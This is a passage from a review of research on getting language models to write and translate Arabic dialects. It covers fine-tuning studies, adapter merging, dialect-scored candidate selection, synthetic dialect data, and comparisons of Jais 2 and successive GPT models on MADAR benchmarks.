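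Fine-tuning taught the models something about which variety of Arabic to write, but often made their translations less accurate. The rating for variety rose in all six comparisons, while the rating for meaning fell in five. Some of the lost accuracy may come from omission. When the fine-tuned Gemma translated into MSA, its BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, was lower for recall than for precision in all thirteen countries, as one would expect if the model left out parts of the conversations.

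Fine-tuning also did not close the gap with the better Arabic-centred models. Gemma's 13.5 BLEU into dialect was still below the scores of ALLaM-7B, Fanar-1-9B and Command R7B Arabic without fine-tuning. It was also barely above the score of about 12 that models got by answering in something close to MSA, so even the best fine-tuned model scored little more than the vocabulary shared by MSA and the dialects would give it.

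Fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B to translate into MSA raised its score by 18 points in one study but did not improve its BLEU score in the other. The obvious difference is the amount of data. Alabdullah and colleagues' best run used some 20,000 pairs per dialect, while ArabCulture-Dialogue has about 270 conversations per country, or fewer for training if the researchers used only part of it. The texts also differ, since a six-turn conversation is much harder to translate completely than a tourist phrase. Al Kautsar and colleagues conclude that limited data of this kind can't teach a model to distinguish many dialects reliably.

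The fine-tuned models also got worse at replying in MSA when asked to. When Llama continued a conversation, the share of its replies that GlotLID identified as the requested dialect rose from 6% to 13%, but the share identified as MSA when the prompt asked for MSA fell from 79% to 70%. For Qwen3-8B, the dialect share rose from 4% to 8% and the MSA share fell from 83% to 74%. GlotLID's labels are unreliable, but less so for MSA, and the same program labelled the replies before and after fine-tuning.

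### Separating raw text from parallel text

Dialects are short of both ordinary text and translated sentences, and *Maastricht University at AMIYA* (Alali and Issam, 2026) comes closest to testing which shortage matters more. In the AMIYA competition, teams adapt language models to Arabic dialects, and the organisers score the results with AL-QASIDA, the test suite by Robinson and colleagues. The Maastricht team entered for the Moroccan, Syrian and Saudi dialects.

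The researchers started from Jais-2-8B-Chat and trained two LoRA corrections for each dialect. For Moroccan, one used 10,000 plain sentences and the other 10,000 English–Moroccan pairs, both from the same public collection. They then merged the two corrections with TIES, a method that discards the smallest changes, picks one direction when the corrections push a parameter in opposite directions, and averages the changes that agree.

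| Jais-2-8B-Chat on Moroccan | ADI2 of replies | chrF++ of translations |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.18 | 31 |
| Plain Moroccan sentences | 0.44 | 33 |
| English–Moroccan pairs | 0.26 | 42 |
| Both, merged | 0.38 | 44 |

Training on plain text made the model's replies to Moroccan prompts much more Moroccan but hardly improved its translations. Training on translation pairs improved the translations by 11 points. That gain is more convincing than those in the other fine-tuning studies because the test sentences came from different collections and translators than the training pairs.

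The comparison gives the English–Moroccan pairs an advantage over the plain Moroccan sentences, so it does not establish that a lack of parallel text is the real cause of poor translation. The pairs contain Moroccan sentences too, so the model gets raw text as well as translations. It also practises translating with instructions like those in the test, whereas the plain sentences came with no instructions. A model that has learned to continue Moroccan text in Moroccan may not apply what it learned when an English prompt asks for a translation.

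Much of the jump from 0.18 to 0.44 must come from bringing out Moroccan that Jais 2 already knew. The model had previously trained on about 600 million tokens of selected dialect, with Moroccan among the largest shares. Ten thousand sentences probably contain a few hundred thousand tokens at most, which is very little text from which to learn a dialect, even with five passes over it. The steering experiments on ALLaM and Fanar support this explanation, since they raised dialect output without any new text.

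The researchers gave the same treatment to Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller general-purpose model. On Syrian, it scored higher than Jais 2 on ADI2 (0.78 against 0.33) but much lower on chrF++ (14 against 43). A model can evidently produce text that automatic dialect scorers rate as Syrian without being able to translate into Syrian.

### Choosing the most dialectal of twenty answers

The Maastricht entry then changed how the model picks its answer. Normally a model writes one answer, a token at a time. In minimum-Bayes-risk (MBR) decoding, it writes several, and a program chooses the one that is most like all the others. If u(h, r) measures how similar candidate h is to candidate r, the program chooses

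the h with the highest average of u(h, r) over the other candidates r

The candidates stand in for the unknown reference translation. An answer that agrees with most of them is less likely to contain an odd mistake, so it has the lowest expected loss, or "risk".

In their main version, Alali and Issam instead score each of 20 generated candidates with ADI2. ADI2 is computed from a single text, so u(h, r) no longer depends on r, and the average is the candidate's own score. The program therefore keeps the most dialectal candidate. The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers for four translations into Moroccan.

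| Candidate | Average similarity to the other three | ADI2 |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | 57 | 0.02 |
| MSA, worded differently | 53 | 0.03 |
| Half MSA, half Moroccan | 53 | 0.25 |
| Moroccan | 33 | 0.65 |

Choosing by similarity gives the first candidate, because a model that leans towards MSA mostly generates MSA. Choosing by ADI2 gives the last. The team's results with the merged Moroccan model follow this pattern.

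| Method of choosing | ADI2 of replies | ADI2 of translations | chrF++ of translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, as usual | 0.38 | 0.27 | 44 |
| Highest ADI2 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 40 |
| MBR with chrF++ as the similarity | 0.24 | 0.30 | 42 |
| ADI2 and chrF++ combined | 0.29 | 0.37 | 41 |

No version improved chrF++. Alali and Issam chose the ADI2 version for the competition because they cared most about dialect, even though it scored four points lower and ran several times slower.

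The gain in ADI2 is partly circular because the team used ADI2 both to select answers and to evaluate them. Picking the best of 20 answers by an imperfect score also favors answers that the score overrates. In the official results, the entry had the highest ADI2 of any team for Syrian and Saudi, but human raters gave those answers only 1.15 and 1.12 for adequacy. If AMIYA used the rating scales from AL-QASIDA, 1 is the lowest possible score. The Moroccan answers scored 1.97 for adequacy and had the highest fluency of any entry, at 3.37.

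The Saudi system also failed at translating from Saudi into English, with a chrF++ of 0.03 out of 100, compared with 50 for Moroccan and 52 for Syrian. The team had only 1,000 Saudi pairs, from a collection of translated video games. A score of 0.03 means the output had almost no letters in common with the English translations, so the model was probably answering in Arabic. If so, training for dialect had overridden the instruction to write English.

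Selecting from the twenty candidates adds nothing to the model, so it could already produce the more dialectal translations. If human raters had confirmed that these were also better Moroccan Arabic, that would be strong evidence that the model's choice of words, and not just its knowledge, holds it back.

### Artificial dialects

Bafna and colleagues fine-tuned M2M-100 and Aya-23 without dialect data, using MSA sentences distorted to imitate dialects. In one version, each grammatical word had a 50% chance of being replaced by an invented one, each word ending a 30% chance, each sound a 5% chance and each content word a 0.1% chance. Another version used ten levels of distortion, from mild to stronger than in the first.

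The table shows BLEU gains over the unchanged models for translation into English from Arabic varieties that the models translated poorly. M2M-100 had seven such varieties and Aya-23 had one.

| Change | M2M-100 | Aya-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 20.2 | 23.5 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary MSA | +0.3 | −1.8 |
| Fine-tuning on random distortions | +0.2 | −2.3 |
| Artificial dialects, one level | +1.0 | +0.4 |
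| Artificial dialects, ten levels | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Ten levels, with MSA grammatical words put into the input | +1.3 | −0.8 |

Fine-tuning Aya-23 on ordinary MSA made its translations worse, so the artificial dialects had to offset that loss before they could improve on the original model. They scored about two points higher than ordinary MSA did. Even so, the largest gain for Arabic is 1.3 points, while the combined method in the last row added 14.1 points for Romance languages on M2M-100.

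The method is cheap and needs no dialect speakers, but it can't supply the words that differ between dialects. No rule converts MSA *jiddan* into Tunisian *barsha*, so a model can learn the pair only from Tunisian text or a dictionary.

### More dialect throughout training

Jais 2 is the fullest attempt to include dialect at every stage of training. Its developers selected dialect text for pretraining, and their instruction examples cover 17 dialects and Arabizi. They also report training the models specifically to translate and identify dialects. They report leading translation results among the open models they compared, but this is their own evaluation.

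Outside tests support part of the claim. When Jon and colleagues compared models on MADAR, the smaller Jais 2 had twice the pooled BLEU of EuroLLM-9B, and the larger one had about three times that of Llama-3.3-70B. The larger Jais 2 also scored 11 points above the smaller one, while Llama-3.3-70B scored less than two points above EuroLLM-9B. Dialect data and size therefore seem to reinforce each other. But the two general-purpose models come from different developers, and Jais 2 may have been trained on some of the test sentences.

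Al Kautsar and colleagues tested Jais-2-8B alongside Jais-7B, an older model adapted from Meta's Llama 2. The first two rows of the table show results on multiple-choice questions about suitable replies in everyday situations. For the other rows, the models continued a conversation.

| | Jais-7B | Jais-2-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, conversation in MSA | 55.4% | 74.0% |
| Correct answers, same conversation in dialect | 49.8% | 71.0% |
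| Judge's rating of replies in MSA (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Judge's rating of replies in dialect (0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Replies identified as the requested dialect | 2.2% | 20.8% |

Jais 2 does better on every measure in the table. It improved more in dialect than in MSA, and the gap on the multiple-choice questions narrowed from 5.6 points to 3.0. But when the prompt asked for MSA, GlotLID recognised 79% of its replies as MSA, compared with 83% for Jais-7B, a small drop like those in the fine-tuned models. Jais 2 also wrote the requested dialect much less often than ALLaM-7B, which did so 36% of the time.

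These comparisons can't show which change was responsible, because the developers replaced the starting point, the vocabulary of tokens, the pretraining text, the instruction examples and the later preference training between the two models. They also released no version of Jais 2 without the dialect data. The Maastricht experiment narrows the possibilities a little. Jais-2-8B still mostly avoided Moroccan before further training, so the dialect data had not removed its tendency to answer in MSA.

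Fine-tuning also takes far fewer resources than training from scratch. Alabdullah and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on rented graphics processors, and storing a small model's numbers in 4 bits cut its memory use by 60% while lowering its score by only 0.3 points. Training Jais 2 from scratch took more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic and 1.6 trillion of other text.

### Larger models without special attention to dialect

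Large general-purpose models have also improved. Beidas and colleagues tested three generations of OpenAI models on MADAR, having them translate from MSA into the dialects of fifteen countries without examples. The table gives the average BLEU scores, multiplied by 100, for some of these countries.

| Dialect | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian | 35 | 41 | 49 |
| Jordanian | 34 | 41 | 47 |
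| Egyptian | 33 | 38 | 44 |
| Moroccan | 26 | 25 | 39 |
| Tunisian | 23 | 25 | 33 |
| Algerian | 26 | 29 | 26 |
| All fifteen | 30 | 34 | 39 |

GPT-5 scored 9 points higher on average than GPT-3.5, about the same gain as some of the fine-tuning experiments achieved. In Al Kautsar and colleagues' test, it scored 27.6 when translating from MSA into dialect, twice the score of the best fine-tuned small model. Larger models learn more from rare material, as the JASMINE models did with Egyptian, so a small share of dialect in the training text may be enough for a model as large as GPT-5. That would explain why the gap is so much wider in small models trained on similar web pages.

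But OpenAI has not disclosed whether it added dialect data or had dialect speakers rate answers, so GPT-5 may have benefited from the same kind of targeted work as the smaller models. MADAR has also been public long enough that its sentences may be in the training data. The scores lack a comparison with MSA, so they show that dialect output came closer to the references but not that the gap closed.

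Translation scores for Moroccan Arabic rose by 13 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, but scores for neighbouring Algerian did not rise. The Algerian result may be a quirk of one run, since GPT-4 had done slightly better. It could also reflect how little Algerian text exists in Arabic script, in which case larger models would help least with the dialects that are translated worst.
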